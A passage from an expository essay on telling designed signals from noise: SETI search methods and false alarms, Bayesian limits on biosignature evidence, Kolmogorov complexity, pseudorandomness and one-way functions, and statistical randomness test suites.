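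Possibly hundreds of lookalikes brightened and faded in many different ways, and BLC1 passed the direction check because the software picked one whose changes happened to fit the telescope's schedule. George and colleagues assume that natural noise is independent from one moment to the next, and call this assumption unrestrictive. That may be fair for noise from space, but a false-alarm rate that ignored human interference would have been badly wrong for BLC1. Observing from two distant sites at once would help, because local interference would rarely affect both.

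BLC1 was artificial, as the narrowness criterion indicated, but it came from human technology, and nobody had intended to produce it.

### Searching without knowing the waveform

A search for narrowband signals is a simple case of *matched filtering*, in which the receiver multiplies the incoming data by a template of the expected signal and adds up the results. The templates in this case are pure tones. If the template is right, the signal's total grows in proportion to the number of samples, while the noise grows only as the square root of that number. A signal one tenth as strong as the noise in each sample would be ten times as strong as the noise after 10,000 samples are added. If the template is wrong, the signal's contributions largely cancel. Garrett notes that to find a more complicated alien waveform, astronomers would have to search an enormous range of templates, which would take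 too much computing for large surveys.

Harp, Ackermann and colleagues (2015), in *The Application of Autocorrelation SETI Search Techniques in a ATA Survey*, compared each signal with a delayed copy of itself instead of a template. If a waveform repeats every three milliseconds, multiplying the recording by a copy shifted by three milliseconds and adding up the products gives a large total, whatever the waveform is. Thin gas between the stars smears wideband signals by delaying their low frequencies, which can keep a matched filter from working. But it smears every repeat in the same way, so the repeats still match each other.

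The method can detect a message that an observer cannot read, provided that the sender uses a limited set of symbols and sends some of them more than once at the same spacing. Perfect compression doesn't necessarily prevent detection, because the pulses that represent the symbols still have the same shapes, but it can weaken the result. Suppose a sender transmits each bit as the same pulse, either upright or inverted. If the bits are random, neighbouring pulses match half the time and are opposites the other half, so their contributions cancel. A more elaborate method adds up the sizes of the matches regardless of sign, but Harp and colleagues could not use it because it takes several orders of magnitude more computing.

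Harp and colleagues pointed the Allen Telescope Array in California at planetary systems and at bright radio sources that astronomers had always assumed were natural. They wanted to know whether any of the known sources contained a disguised message, because a transmitter sending thousands of bits per second or more would look like a steady natural source to most telescopes, which average over such rapid changes. Their test detects repeated waveforms. As far as the team knew, only engineered signals could trigger it. Pulsars flash regularly but do not trigger it, because the radio wave inside each flash is different.

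The team found ten signals that were invisible in ordinary spectra. One was in a band reserved for radio astronomy and had gone unnoticed at the observatory for nearly a decade. Another repeated every 10.000 milliseconds, a round number in human units, suggesting a human source. Each unidentified signal appeared in more than one direction, so the team attributed them all to human transmitters.

The survey was small, with 89 observations of 23 bright sources at various frequencies, and none contained an alien signal. If 5% of such observations would reveal one, the chance of finding none in 89 would be about 1%, so the team could rule out rates above 5% with 99% confidence. The abstract gives a limit of 1%, which 89 observations cannot support at that confidence. Autocorrelation also needs a much stronger signal, because it compares one noisy recording with another. To be equally detectable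 in this survey, a repeating wideband signal needed about 10,000 times the total power of a narrowband one.

Zenil and colleagues instead look for the arrangement of the data that makes it simplest. *An Optimal, Universal and Agnostic Decoding Method for Message Reconstruction* (2023) applies this method to the Arecibo message, the 1,679-bit picture described earlier. The method arranges the bits in grids of different widths and estimates the Kolmogorov complexity of each grid by breaking it into small blocks and looking them up in a table. The table comes from running large numbers of small programs and recording how often they print each block, on the principle that blocks many programs print are simple. At most widths the estimate is close to that for random data, but at the right width it drops sharply.

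According to the captions of figures reproduced in Cowing (2024), *Decoding Geometric Properties in Non-Random Data from First Information-Theoretic Principles*, the researchers enlarged the picture sixfold in each direction before this test, which made its structure easier to find. Their measure was the most sensitive, but ordinary compression and entropy also ranked the right width among the best candidates.

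Trying many arrangements raises the risk of finding a pattern by luck, but the risk can be kept small. No compression scheme can shorten more than about one random string in a million by 20 bits, because there are too few shorter strings. An observer who tries 1,000 widths therefore has at most about a one-in-1,000 chance of seeing a saving that large in random data. To find a pattern this way, the observer needs the sender to have left more than 20 bits of redundancy. *Non-Random Data Encodes its Geometric and Topological Dimensions* (Zenil and Abrahão, 2024) accepts this limitation, stating that white noise should not yield a meaningful message under any interpretation and that a sender can add redundancy to keep the receiver from reading meaning into noise. The paper's method can help an observer read an unfamiliar format, but it does not help with an output that already looks random.

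### A planet's combined radio leakage

Garrett proposes looking for civilisations that are not trying to contact anyone. The Earth used to have fairly few powerful narrowband transmitters, mostly for radio and television. It now has vast numbers of phones, base stations and other weak transmitters that use wide bands. From a distance, their signals would combine into faint emission across a wide range of frequencies, which conventional searches would treat as noise.

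Simulations suggest that the Earth leaks about 400 watts per hertz at 1 to 2 GHz. Garrett multiplies this by 1,000 to represent a civilisation that uses about 1,000 times as much energy as humanity. From 33 light years away, that leakage would have a brightness of about 33 microjanskys (one microjansky is 10⁻³² watts per square metre per hertz). A worldwide network of radio telescopes can reach a noise level of about 1 microjansky in ten hours, so it would easily detect the leakage.

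Broadband emission hardly changes when its source accelerates, so astronomers can add up data over long periods. With 1,000 hours of observation on the planned Square Kilometre Array, the noise would fall to 0.05 microjanskys, and the same civilisation would be detectable at 326 light years, with a signal about seven times the noise. The Earth's present leakage would be detectable at that level only out to about ten light years. The 326-light-year range depends on Garrett's assumption that leakage grows in proportion to energy use, which is doubtful if transmitters keep getting weaker and more efficient.

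Detecting a faint radio source is only the beginning, since the sky is full of them. Garrett lists several properties that would together suggest a technological planet:

- It would be very compact, so a natural source would need a temperature of at least a million kelvin to look as bright for its size.
- It would move across the sky with a nearby star, while staying slightly offset from it.
- Its spectrum would have notches and sharp edges, caused by gases in the atmosphere or by rules about who may use which frequencies.
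- Its brightness would vary regularly as the planet turned.
- Its radio waves would have almost no overall polarisation, because they would come from millions of unrelated transmitters.

Each property helps to exclude some *confounders*, which are natural or accidental processes that produce the same observation as design. Distant galaxies are the most numerous confounders, but they don't move measurably across the sky. Brown dwarfs can move with the rest of their system and vary regularly, but their emission is often strongly polarised. Pulsars are compact, but their emission weakens quickly as frequency increases. Garrett argues that no single property would be decisive.

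Several of these tests would fail well before the maximum range. At 33 light years, the telescope network could show that the source's effective temperature was above 1.1 million kelvin. This lower limit falls in proportion to the source's apparent brightness, so at 326 light years it would be only about 11,000 kelvin, which many ordinary galaxies exceed. If the signal is only seven times the noise, splitting the data into ten frequency bands, or ten times of day, would leave each part at about twice the noise, and only the largest notches or daily changes would be detectable. Motion with a nearby star would remain useful, but it would not distinguish a technological planet from a natural source in the same system.

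### Waste heat

A civilisation's machines would give off heat even if it encrypted or compressed every message it sent, or sent none. In 1960, the physicist Freeman Dyson suggested looking for civilisations that surround their star with structures to collect its light. Almost all the energy they used would eventually have to leave as heat. A complete shell with the radius of the Earth's orbit around a star like the Sun would settle at about 390 kelvin and shine mostly in the infrared, at a wavelength of about 7 micrometres. A shell 100 times wider would be ten times colder and shine at wavelengths ten times longer, but give off the same total power.

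Project Hephaistos searches for stars with this kind of excess infrared light. According to Kipping, the project compared about 320,000 infrared sources with models of stars surrounded by partial shells. About 11,000 were broadly consistent with the models, and further tests left seven.

Dust can also cause an excess of infrared light, because it absorbs light and re-emits it as heat. The dust doesn't have to be near the star. Astronomers later found background radio sources that appear close to some of the seven candidates in the sky. A distant, dusty galaxy can be bright at both radio and infrared wavelengths, and if an infrared telescope cannot separate it from a star in front of it, the star will seem to give off excess heat. Such alignments are rare, but the search was large. If only one star in 50,000 had a suitable galaxy behind it, a sample of 320,000 would still contain about six.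 This is the base-rate problem again, and solving it takes a sharper image or a lower false-alarm rate. Measuring the excess heat more accurately would not reveal where it came from.

### Confounders that nobody has thought of

Astronomers could look for background galaxies because they knew such galaxies existed. Unknown confounders are harder to allow for. Kipping gives the example of phosphine. In 2020, researchers proposed this gas as a sign of life because it had no known non-biological source on rocky planets. After another team reported phosphine on Venus, chemists suggested several ways it could form there without life.

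Kipping then calculates how much a survey can prove if nobody knows how common confounders are. Suppose that life or technology produces the sign on a fraction f of targets, and that confounders produce it on any target with probability C. A target lacks the sign only if neither process produces it, so the chance of a positive result is

1 − (1 − f)(1 − C).

Even with a perfect detector, a high rate of positives could come from either process. Kipping represents ignorance of f and C by treating every value of each between 0 and 1 as equally likely beforehand. The evidence is then a *Bayes factor*, a likelihood ratio with each probability averaged over the unknown values. Kipping calls a factor above 10 strong evidence.

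The best possible case for life is that all N targets test positive. If there is no life, the average probability of this is 1/(N + 1). If life is possible, the probability is larger by a factor of

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(N + 1),

which is therefore the Bayes factor in favour of life. It grows very slowly. For 25 targets, about the number planned for NASA's proposed Habitable Worlds Observatory, it is only 3.9. It reaches 10 at 12,366 targets, every one of which would have to be positive. Another standard way of representing ignorance about f and C raises the requirement to 44 trillion. A third, which Kipping devised so that every possible number of positives would be equally likely beforehand, raises it to 67 trillion. Evidence of absence is much easier to get. Under the first assumption, nine targets with no positives would be strong evidence that the sign of life is absent.

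Even a little knowledge about confounders greatly changes the number of targets needed. If astronomers could be sure C was at most 0.9, 14 positives out of 14 would be enough. A ceiling of 0.99 would require 83 targets, and a ceiling of 0.999 would require 461. Kipping doubts that anyone could justify choosing one ceiling over another.

Kipping also applies the formula to Project Hephaistos. With 11,000 positives among 320,000 sources, it favours confounders alone over a mixture of confounders and aliens by a factor of about 29. But the formula treats f and C identically, so it would favour aliens alone over a mixture by the same factor. A low rate of positives therefore suggests a single cause, but can't show whether that cause is confounders or aliens.

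Kipping's solution is to compare two groups of targets. Life must be more common in one group, but confounders must be equally common in both. A shared confounder rate, however high, raises both counts together, so it cannot explain a large difference between them. Suppose each group has 12 targets, with ten positives in the first and two in the second. Confounders alone are very unlikely to produce both results at the same rate, and the Bayes factor in favour of life is about 28. Pooling the same 24 targets would give 12 positives and a Bayes factor of 0.7, which is slight evidence against life.

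With 24 targets there are 169 possible pairs of counts, and 40 of them (24%) would be strong evidence for life. With 76 or more targets, at least half of the possible pairs would be. These are shares of the possible outcomes, not chances of success, which depend on how common life is and how much the two groups differ. Comparing the groups adds no evidence for life if it is equally common in both.

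Suitable groups are hard to find because planets that differ enough to have different amounts of life will probably also differ in their chemistry, and so in their confounders. Kipping tentatively suggests comparing planets that are alone in their star's habitable zone with planets that share it, because life might spread between neighbours. If it does, planets with neighbours should be inhabited more often, and there is no obvious reason for confounders to follow the same pattern.

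Radio astronomers compare scans taken with a telescope pointed at a star with scans taken with it pointed away. They expect interference to be equally common in both sets, so any difference should come from the star. For the candidate signal BLC1, interference was not equally common in both, and the comparison wrongly suggested that the signal came from the star.

### Beacons, by-products and hidden signals

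The narrowband criterion is best at finding beacons, whose senders want strangers to notice them. It can also find powerful transmitters that aliens use for their own purposes. It is of little use against a sender who wants to stay hidden and can spread the signal over a wide band. Complexity-based decoding also has a limit, since it works only on messages with redundancy, whether the sender left it there deliberately or carelessly.

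Waste heat and combined leakage are by-products of technology. Searches for them don't depend on the contents of messages, so they could reveal a civilisation that was trying to hide its messages. But they would not show whether any particular emission contained a message.

Of the methods here, autocorrelation is the most promising for detecting a message disguised as a natural source. Harp and colleagues consider a transmitter that records a quasar's noise and sends a delayed copy towards Earth, encoding information in the length of the delay. Each copy would be real quasar noise, so no statistical test of the copy alone could reveal the scheme. Autocorrelation could still detect it by matching the copy with the original, if the delay stayed steady for long enough. This would not work if the sender repeated nothing.

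An alternative is to specify only P and flag whatever doesn't fit. Vidal, Fields and colleagues (2026), in *The Search for Technosignatures*, recommend this kind of anomaly detection because it makes few assumptions about aliens. It could find engineered signals that nobody has imagined, but it would also flag unfamiliar natural phenomena. The first pulsar was such an anomaly, and its discoverers labelled it LGM-1, for "Little Green Men". Anomaly detection would also miss a signal whose measured properties all matched P.

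Astronomers have carried out more than 200 searches since 1960 without a confirmed detection. *Undetected Past Contacts with Technological Species* (Grimaldi, 2026) notes that telescopes may have recorded artificial signals that nobody recognised, and calculates what such missed signals would imply for searches today. A 95% chance that a signal from within a few hundred light years is detectable now would require an implausibly large number of missed signals over the past 65 years. That number could exceed the number of habitable planets in the region. A few missed signals from across the galaxy are more plausible, but they would give astronomers little reason to expect another one from nearby.

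## What limited computing power hides from an observer

The Allen Telescope Array team knew of a more thorough test than the one it ran, but that test needed far too much computing power. Many observers face the same limit, and for some outputs no realistic increase in computing power would help them. It is easiest to see what they miss by first considering an observer with unlimited computing power.

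### The ideal test

An observer with unlimited computing power could look for the shortest program that prints an output x. The length of that program is the Kolmogorov complexity of x, written K(x). A million alternating 0s and 1s have a very low complexity because a one-line program prints them. A million coin flips almost certainly have a complexity close to a million bits, because no program much shorter than the string itself will print it. Changing the programming language changes K(x) by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates between the two languages. This constant hardly matters for a million bits, but it can dominate the measurement for a string as short as String B.

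The *randomness deficiency* of an n-bit string x is n − K(x), the number of bits saved by replacing x with the shortest program that outputs it. Finzi and colleagues note that it can serve as a test statistic for the null hypothesis that x came from coin flips. To use it, the observer needs to know how often coin flips produce a large deficiency by chance, and a counting argument is enough to show this.

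Suppose that no program is the beginning of another, as with the codewords of the four-symbol code, and that the computer reads coin flips in place of a program. The flips begin with a particular program of length L with probability 1/2^L. They can begin with at most one program, and some sequences of flips keep the computer running forever, so these probabilities add up to less than 1. Every program of n − c bits or fewer has a probability of at least 1/2^(n−c), so there are fewer than 2^(n−c) such programs. Each program prints one string, and there are 2^n strings of n bits, so fewer than 1 in 2^c of them can be shortened by c bits or more. That proportion is the false-alarm rate of an observer who flags every string with a deficiency of at least c.

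This test also comes close to solving the problem of the unknown Q. If a program can calculate the engineered distribution Q, it can use Q to compress x to about log₂(1/Q(x)) bits. The deficiency of x is therefore at least the base-2 logarithm of the likelihood ratio, minus a constant and the length of a description of Q. A million tosses of the 51% coin give about 289 bits of evidence on average, and describing the bias should take far fewer bits. The observer doesn't have to suspect a biased coin in advance, because the search for the shortest program covers every computable pattern.

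Even this test can't make up for a missing key, because no short program prints the RAND digits. If the table were supplied as an extra input, a program could produce a message enciphered with those digits from only the starting position and the plain text, so a long message would have a large deficiency.

Mathematicians first tried to define a random infinite sequence as one that passes every statistical test, but no sequence can, because any sequence y fails the test "differs from y", which a random sequence passes with probability 1. In 1966, Per Martin-Löf required a random sequence to pass only those tests that a computer program can carry out. A sequence has this property, called *Martin-Löf randomness*, exactly when some fixed constant limits the deficiency of its first n bits for every n. The binary digits of π fail this requirement, because one short program can print any number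 of them.

### Why nobody can run it

No program can compute K(x) for every string. If one could, a programmer could add a few lines to it that go through all strings in order and print the first with K(x) above a billion bits. The combined program might be a million bits long, yet it would print a string that no program shorter than a billion bits can print, which is a contradiction.

An observer can still find upper bounds on K(x) by running all short programs side by side. If one of them prints x, the observer has proved that x is simple. But other short programs will still be running, and no general method can determine which will ever stop. The observer can therefore prove that structure is present but usually cannot prove that it is absent. Gregory Chaitin showed in 1974 that every formal proof system has a limit L and cannot prove that any particular string has complexity greater than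 L, although nearly all long strings do. According to Finzi and colleagues, L is often no more than a few thousand bits.

A time limit removes this obstacle. The *time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity* K^t(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints x within t steps, where t depends on the length of x. An observer can compute it by trying every program and stopping each one when its time is up. For a string of 1,000 bits, however, that could mean trying about 2^1000 programs, which is too many to run in practice.

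### Pseudorandom output

A *pseudorandom generator* G turns a random seed of k bits into a longer string of n bits. If D is a test that flags some strings and not others, its *distinguishing advantage* is

|Pr[D flags G(s)] − Pr[D flags u]|,

where s is a random seed and u is a string of n random bits. This is the gap between the test's power and its false-alarm rate. For G to be pseudorandom, every test that runs in polynomial time (a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of k) must have a negligible advantage, one that eventually falls below 1/k, 1/k², 1/k³ and every other such fraction as k grows.

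An observer with unlimited time could try every seed. If the seed has 128 bits, a computer trying a billion billion seeds per second would need about 11 trillion years to try them all.

Collecting more strings helps much less than it would with a biased coin. Suppose an observer has a test that tells m pseudorandom strings, each from its own seed, from m random strings with advantage a. If the random strings are replaced with pseudorandom ones one at a time, the rate at which the test flags its input changes by a in total, so at least one replacement must change it by a/m or more. An observer could turn that step into a test of a single string by generating the other m − 1 strings itself. So if no feasible test of one string has an advantage above 1/2^80, no feasible test of a million strings can have an advantage above about 1/2^60.

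Andrew Yao proved in 1982 that a generator's output passes every feasible test for randomness if and only if no feasible method can guess the next bit from the earlier ones noticeably more than half the time. A good predictor can serve as a test, since the observer can flag strings whose bits it guesses correctly. A test can also be turned into a predictor. Suppose a test flags 1,000-bit pseudorandom strings 10 percentage points more often than random ones. If an observer replaces the bits of a random string with pseudorandom bits one at a time, starting from the left, at least one replacement must raise the flagging rate by at least 0.01 percentage points. The observer can predict that bit by guessing its value, filling in the rest of the string with coin flips, and running the test. If the test flags the string, the observer keeps the guess, and otherwise reverses it. The prediction will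 be right at least 50.01% of the time. Yao's result is a computational version of Shannon's link between prediction and compression, and it lets cryptographers rule out every feasible test by ruling out feasible prediction.

### The assumption about one-way functions

Pseudorandom generators exist only if *one-way functions* exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to invert on typical outputs. A generator that doubles the length of its seed must itself be one-way, because anyone who could invert it could test whether a string came from it by looking for a seed that produces that string.

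Cryptographers have also proved the converse, that any one-way function can be used to build a generator. The simplest case is a one-way function f that only rearranges the k-bit strings, so that f(s) is random whenever s is. The seed consists of s and a random choice of some of its positions. The generator outputs f(s), the chosen positions, and one extra bit that records whether s has an odd number of 1s at those positions. Oded Goldreich and Leonid Levin proved that anyone who could predict the extra bit much better than chance could use the predictions to recover s from f(s). The output is only one bit longer than the seed, but repeating the process can make it much longer.

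Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. In *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity*, Liu and Pass (2020) call the question of whether they exist the most important open problem in cryptography. A proof that they do would also show that P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems whose solutions are quick to check are not quick to solve. Checking a proposed seed is quick, so if P equals NP, finding one is quick too, at least in theory. But proving P ≠ NP would not be enough for cryptography, because it would show only that some instances of a problem are hard, and a one-way function has to be hard to invert on typical outputs.

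P versus NP was still open in late November 2026 (Basu and Sabin, 2026, *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*). A few days earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI had released AI-assisted proofs of a related conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, which researchers have regarded as a warm-up for P ≠ NP since the 1970s (Aaronson, 2026, *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*). The proofs show that circuits that add and multiply need more than a polynomial number of steps to compute a quantity called the permanent, but they do not establish that any function is one-way.

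Other recent results have weakened particular candidates for one-way functions. Liu and Pass list factoring, discrete logarithms and lattice problems as the best-known candidates. A large quantum computer could solve the first two, so standards bodies have been moving to lattices. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic released a quantum algorithm, found by AI, for the structured lattice problems behind some of the main new standards. Aaronson's *Now It Can Be Told* (2026) explains that the algorithm's running time grows only slightly faster than a polynomial, but its constants seem to make it impractical even on a full-scale quantum computer. The US standards agency NIST (2026) said it remained confident in its post-quantum standards.

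Two days after Anthropic's release, the NSA and two other US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use, but that these posed no immediate and widespread threat. The agencies did not name any algorithms. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects guesses from outside experts, some of whom suspect an attack on common elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer. Nobody has confirmed this. The NSA also told operators of classified systems to remove several encryption methods, but Matishak and Martin (2026) point out in *Feds* that the NSA does not say in its guidance that anyone has broken them.

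Public speculation has centred on RSA and elliptic curves, which let strangers exchange keys and verify signatures, but a pseudorandom generator doesn't need either. Finzi and colleagues give the example of JAX, a software library that produces random numbers by encrypting 1, 2, 3 and so on with a block cipher, using the seed as the key. To rule out pseudorandomness altogether, someone would have to show how to invert every candidate one-way function, or just Levin's *universal one-way function*, an artificial construction that is one-way if any function is. Assuming that some one-way function exists is therefore much safer than assuming that any particular public-key system is secure.

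### A pattern that some observers provably miss

Some results about limited observers need no unproven assumption. For example, a string might consist of 999 random bits followed by a parity bit that makes the total number of 1s even. Only half of all 1,000-bit strings can be produced this way, so the total variation distance from coin flips is 0.5, and an observer who checks the parity of 20 such strings will detect the pattern.

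A test that ignores any one bit of each string has an advantage of exactly zero, however long it runs and however many strings it examines. The other 999 bits take every possible pattern equally often, because the ignored bit can always make the total even. Reading every bit is not enough on its own. A test that flags a string when its number of 1s exceeds some threshold has an advantage of at most 1.3 percentage points, because it checks how large the count is rather than whether it is even.

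Constant-depth circuits also fail. They have a fixed number of layers of AND and OR gates, each with any number of inputs. In a two-layer example, each AND gate checks for a pattern, and a final OR gate flags the string if any pattern is present. If an AND gate left out one bit, the circuit would flag two strings that differ only in that bit, and one of them would have odd parity. Each AND gate therefore has to read all 1,000 bits and can match only one string, so the circuit needs 2^999 AND gates.

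Extra layers reduce the number of gates needed, but in the 1980s Johan Håstad and others proved that for any fixed number of layers, it still has to grow faster than any polynomial as the strings get longer. Smaller circuits do barely better than guessing. The proofs set most of the inputs at random. An AND gate with many inputs almost certainly receives a 0, which fixes its output. After a few rounds of this, a small circuit's answer barely depends on its remaining inputs, while parity still depends on every one of them.

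A machine with a single bit of memory can compute parity, which these circuits can't. It reads the string from left to right and flips its memory at every 1, so its memory holds the parity at the end. The machine can't count to three, but it can take 1,000 steps in sequence to read 1,000 bits, whereas the circuit has to finish in a fixed number of layers. A circuit could also compute parity if its depth grew with the length of the string. Combining the bits in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, and so on, takes only ten levels for 1,000 bits. It can therefore be misleading to call one observer weaker than another without specifying what each one lacks.

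The one-bit machine does have to be told which bits to include. Suppose instead that the last bit gives the parity of a secret subset of the others. There are 2^999 possible subsets, but each string supplies one equation about the secret, and an observer with a little over 1,000 strings can find the subset by solving the equations. Then suppose that noise flips one in eight of the final bits. Solving the equations works only if they are correct, and the chance that 1,000 strings are all free of errors is about 1 in 10^58. Cryptographers conjecture that no feasible method finds the subset once the strings are long enough, and they use this problem as a candidate one-way function. The strings still contain plenty of evidence, since an observer who knew the subset could detect the pattern from only a few dozen of them.

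### Finding hidden simplicity in general

Liu and Pass connect cryptography to the ideal test from the start of this discussion. They prove that one-way functions exist if and only if K^t is *mildly hard on average*. Mildly hard means that, for some polynomial p, every feasible algorithm gets K^t(x) wrong for at least a fraction 1/p(n) of n-bit strings x, once n is large enough. The result holds for every polynomial time limit t that is at least slightly greater than the string's length.

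An algorithm that always guesses that a string's complexity equals its length will be close to right for nearly every string. For 1,000-bit strings, this guess is within about 20 bits for all but roughly one string in a million. But it is far off for every simple string, so it is useless to someone looking for design. Liu and Pass prove that any feasible algorithm that succeeded even slightly more often than this guess would break one-way functions.

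The proof that hardness gives a one-way function uses a function whose input is a number ℓ and a string of bits. The function runs the first ℓ bits as a program for t steps, then outputs ℓ and whatever the program printed. This is easy to compute. Inverting it means finding a program of length ℓ that prints a given string within t steps. An observer who could do that could find the string's K^t by trying ℓ = 1, 2, 3 and so on until one worked. So if K^t is hard to compute, the function must be hard to invert at least some of the time, and a standard construction turns such a function into a fully one-way one.

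In the opposite direction, suppose that one-way functions exist. Then pseudorandom generators exist too. A generator's output has a low K^t, since a short program can contain the seed and the generator, while random strings almost always have a high one. An algorithm that always computed K^t correctly would tell them apart, but one that is only usually right could be wrong about every pseudorandom string. If a generator stretches 500 bits to 1,000, its outputs make up at most one in 2^500 strings, too few to affect the algorithm's average accuracy. Liu and Pass therefore use a generator that adds only a few bits and preserves nearly all the randomness of the seed. Its outputs are common enough that an algorithm can't get them all wrong and still have high average accuracy.

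Recognising hidden simplicity in general is therefore as hard as breaking cryptography. This doesn't imply that any particular pattern is hard to recognise. A string of a million alternating bits, for example, is still easy. The theorem also concerns only programs with a time limit, and *Hardness Conjectures as Information Constraints* (2026) stresses that computing K^t is a different task from certifying that a string is random when programs have no time limit.

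A later result concerns compression, which is closer to what observers actually do. *On one-way functions and the average time complexity of almost-optimal compression* (2024) proves that one-way functions exist if and only if some efficient source produces outputs that are hard, on average, to compress almost to their Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that generates them. If there were no one-way functions, an observer could compress typical outputs of any efficient source nearly that far, and could therefore detect every pseudorandom generator.

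### Structure that a limited observer can learn

K^t is a poor measure of what an observer can learn from an output. A million pseudorandom bits from a 128-bit seed have a K^t of 128 bits plus the length of the generator, because the shortest program can contain the seed. An observer who doesn't have the seed can't find that program. Finzi and colleagues propose measures that depend on what the observer can feasibly do.

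They start from a *two-part code*, which describes data by first giving a model and then giving the data in a code based on the model. The model M is a program that assigns a probability to every possible output, and it must be able to calculate these probabilities and draw samples within a time limit T. The best model for a source X is the one that minimises

|M| + E[log₂(1/M(X))],

where |M| is the length of the model in bits and E denotes an average over the outputs of X. For the best model, the first term is the *epiplexity* of the source, which measures the structure that the observer can learn. The second is its *time-bounded entropy*, which measures what remains unpredictable.

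A source that prints either 0101… or 1010… with equal probability has very little epiplexity or entropy, since a short model predicts everything except the first bit. A sequence of n coin flips has negligible epiplexity and n bits of entropy. To an observer limited to polynomial time, pseudorandom output looks almost the same as coin flips. Finzi and colleagues prove that if no feasible test can distinguish n pseudorandom bits from coin flips with an advantage above ε, those bits have a time-bounded entropy of more than n − 2 − nε and an epiplexity of at most a constant plus nε. With a million bits and a tiny ε, even the best feasible model shortens the encoding by no more than about two bits on average, while an observer who knew the seed could shorten it by nearly a million.

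A model's probabilities add up to one, so it can shorten at most 1 in 2^c of all n-bit strings by c bits or more. If it did so noticeably more often for pseudorandom strings, flagging the strings it shortens by that much would be a feasible test with a noticeable advantage, and no such test exists. The model's average saving on pseudorandom strings therefore has to be tiny.

Limited computing power also makes the order of information matter. For an observer with unlimited time, describing a seed and then the generator's output takes about as many bits as describing them in the reverse order. A limited observer can calculate the output from the seed, but given only the output, it may still need all 128 bits to describe the seed. *One-Way Functions and Polynomial Time Dimension* (2024) cites a proof by Luc Longpré and Sarah Mocas that this symmetry fails for time-bounded complexity if one-way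 functions exist.

Searching through all possible models is infeasible, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. A simple estimate is the area between a network's loss curve (its prediction error during training) and its final loss. The network has nothing to learn from pseudorandom data, so the curve should stay almost flat. An observer who sees a flat curve cannot tell whether the data are random, pseudorandom or merely too hard for that network. A falling curve reveals structure but doesn't show that anyone put it there on purpose, because chaotic physical systems and simple cellular automata also produce learnable structure without anyone having put a message in them.

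### Cheap to produce, infeasible to recognise

These results favour the producer. Each extra bit in the seed doubles the number of seeds an observer must try but adds very little to the producer's work. With a million times more computing power, an observer can search seeds only about 20 bits longer. A producer with a phone could therefore defeat an observer with a large data centre, if the observer has no better method than trying seeds. That observer would do better to look for a new algorithm than to buy more hardware, which is why recent AI discoveries in cryptography matter more to detection than faster chips do.

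The producer could keep some advantage even if one-way functions in the full sense did not exist. Finzi and colleagues note that cryptographers have also studied smaller gaps, such as one in which the observer's work grows as the square of the producer's. If the producer took a billion steps, the observer would need a billion billion, which an observer with enough resources might manage.

### What the theorems leave open

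The theorems describe what happens as seeds grow longer, so they don't guarantee that any particular cipher with a 128-bit key is secure. Confidence in real ciphers comes mostly from years of failed attempts to break them.

They also assume a random, secret seed. If a program takes its seed from the clock, in whole seconds, an observer who knows the year has to try only about 32 million seeds, however long the seed appears to be. Reusing a seed is also dangerous, as Soviet clerks' duplicate pads showed. The observer may also get the seed from the producer's computer or staff. Soghoian recalls that the documents Edward Snowden leaked revealed a lot about how the NSA hacked systems and planted backdoors in hardware and standards, but very little about its success in breaking codes mathematically. This is consistent with hacking and backdoors being easier than breaking codes, though it may instead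 reflect what the agency kept most secret.

Most importantly, a pseudorandom string looks like coin flips, which an observer rarely expects to see. A thousand random-looking bits in the middle of an English essay would attract attention. To pass unnoticed, an output has to follow the natural distribution P. Hiding a pattern in samples from P is a further problem, which some watermarks for AI-generated text address using one-way functions. Many outputs also have to work, which limits what they can hide, since a program has to run and an answer has to be correct. If only eight answers are acceptable, the choice among them can carry at most three bits, and if only one is, it can't carry any.

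## What statistical tests of randomness show

Nobody can run the ideal test for hidden structure, so observers check for particular patterns instead. Engineers who build random number generators for simulations, lotteries and encryption use software suites that bundle many such checks. Unlike most observers, they know the natural distribution P exactly, because good output should look like independent flips of a fair coin. Q is harder to specify, because a string can depart from randomness in endless ways and each test is suited to only a few of them.

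### How a test suite works

The best-known suite is NIST's SP 800-22, which Rukhin, Soto and colleagues (2010), in *A Statistical Test Suite for Random and Pseudorandom Number Generators*, describe. It has 15 kinds of test. The simplest, the frequency test, compares the number of ones in a string of n bits with the number of zeros:

s = |ones − zeros| / √n.

The test then calculates a *p-value*, the probability that fair coin flips would produce an s at least this large. If a million bits contain 2,000 more ones than zeros, s is 2 and the p-value is about 0.046. Rukhin and colleagues recommend flagging a string only if its p-value is below a threshold between 0.001 and 0.01, so this string passes. A million tosses of the 51% coin would typically produce 20,000 more ones than zeros, which gives an s of 20 and a p-value below 10^−80.

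The string 010101… has equal numbers of ones and zeros, so it passes the frequency test with a p-value of 1. But it fails the runs test, which counts unbroken stretches of the same bit. A million bits of this string contain a million runs, about twice the 500,000 or so expected in random bits. Other tests in the suite check for periodic signals, measure the distance between repeats of a short pattern, or find the shortest linear rule that reproduces a block of bits.

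*TestU01*, by L'Ecuyer and Simard, presents a larger collection of tests. Its most demanding battery, BigCrush, applies 106 tests to about 275 billion numbers. In their trials, Microsoft Excel's generator failed 22 of these tests and Java's standard generator failed 21. They don't claim that any battery is complete. Every generator that works by a fixed rule must fail some test, and in their view the good ones fail only tests that are very hard to think of or too slow to run.

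### Failing by chance

A perfectly random source fails a test at the 1% level once in a hundred tries on average. Its chance of failing at least one of 15 independent tests is 1 − 0.99^15, or about 14%.

A perfect source is much more likely to fail at least one test in SP 800-22 than it would be if the suite had only 15 tests, because some of the 15 kinds consist of many separate tests. One kind searches for up to 148 short patterns. Rukhin and colleagues ran 161 of the tests and found little overlap between them. With 161 independent tests, a perfect source would fail at least one about 80% of the time. Sýs, Říha and colleagues (2015) give the same figure for truly random data in *On the interpretation of results from the NIST statistical test suite*. They ran the suite on 819,200 sequences from a quantum source and concluded that a sequence can still count as random at the 1% level if it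 fails fewer than seven tests.

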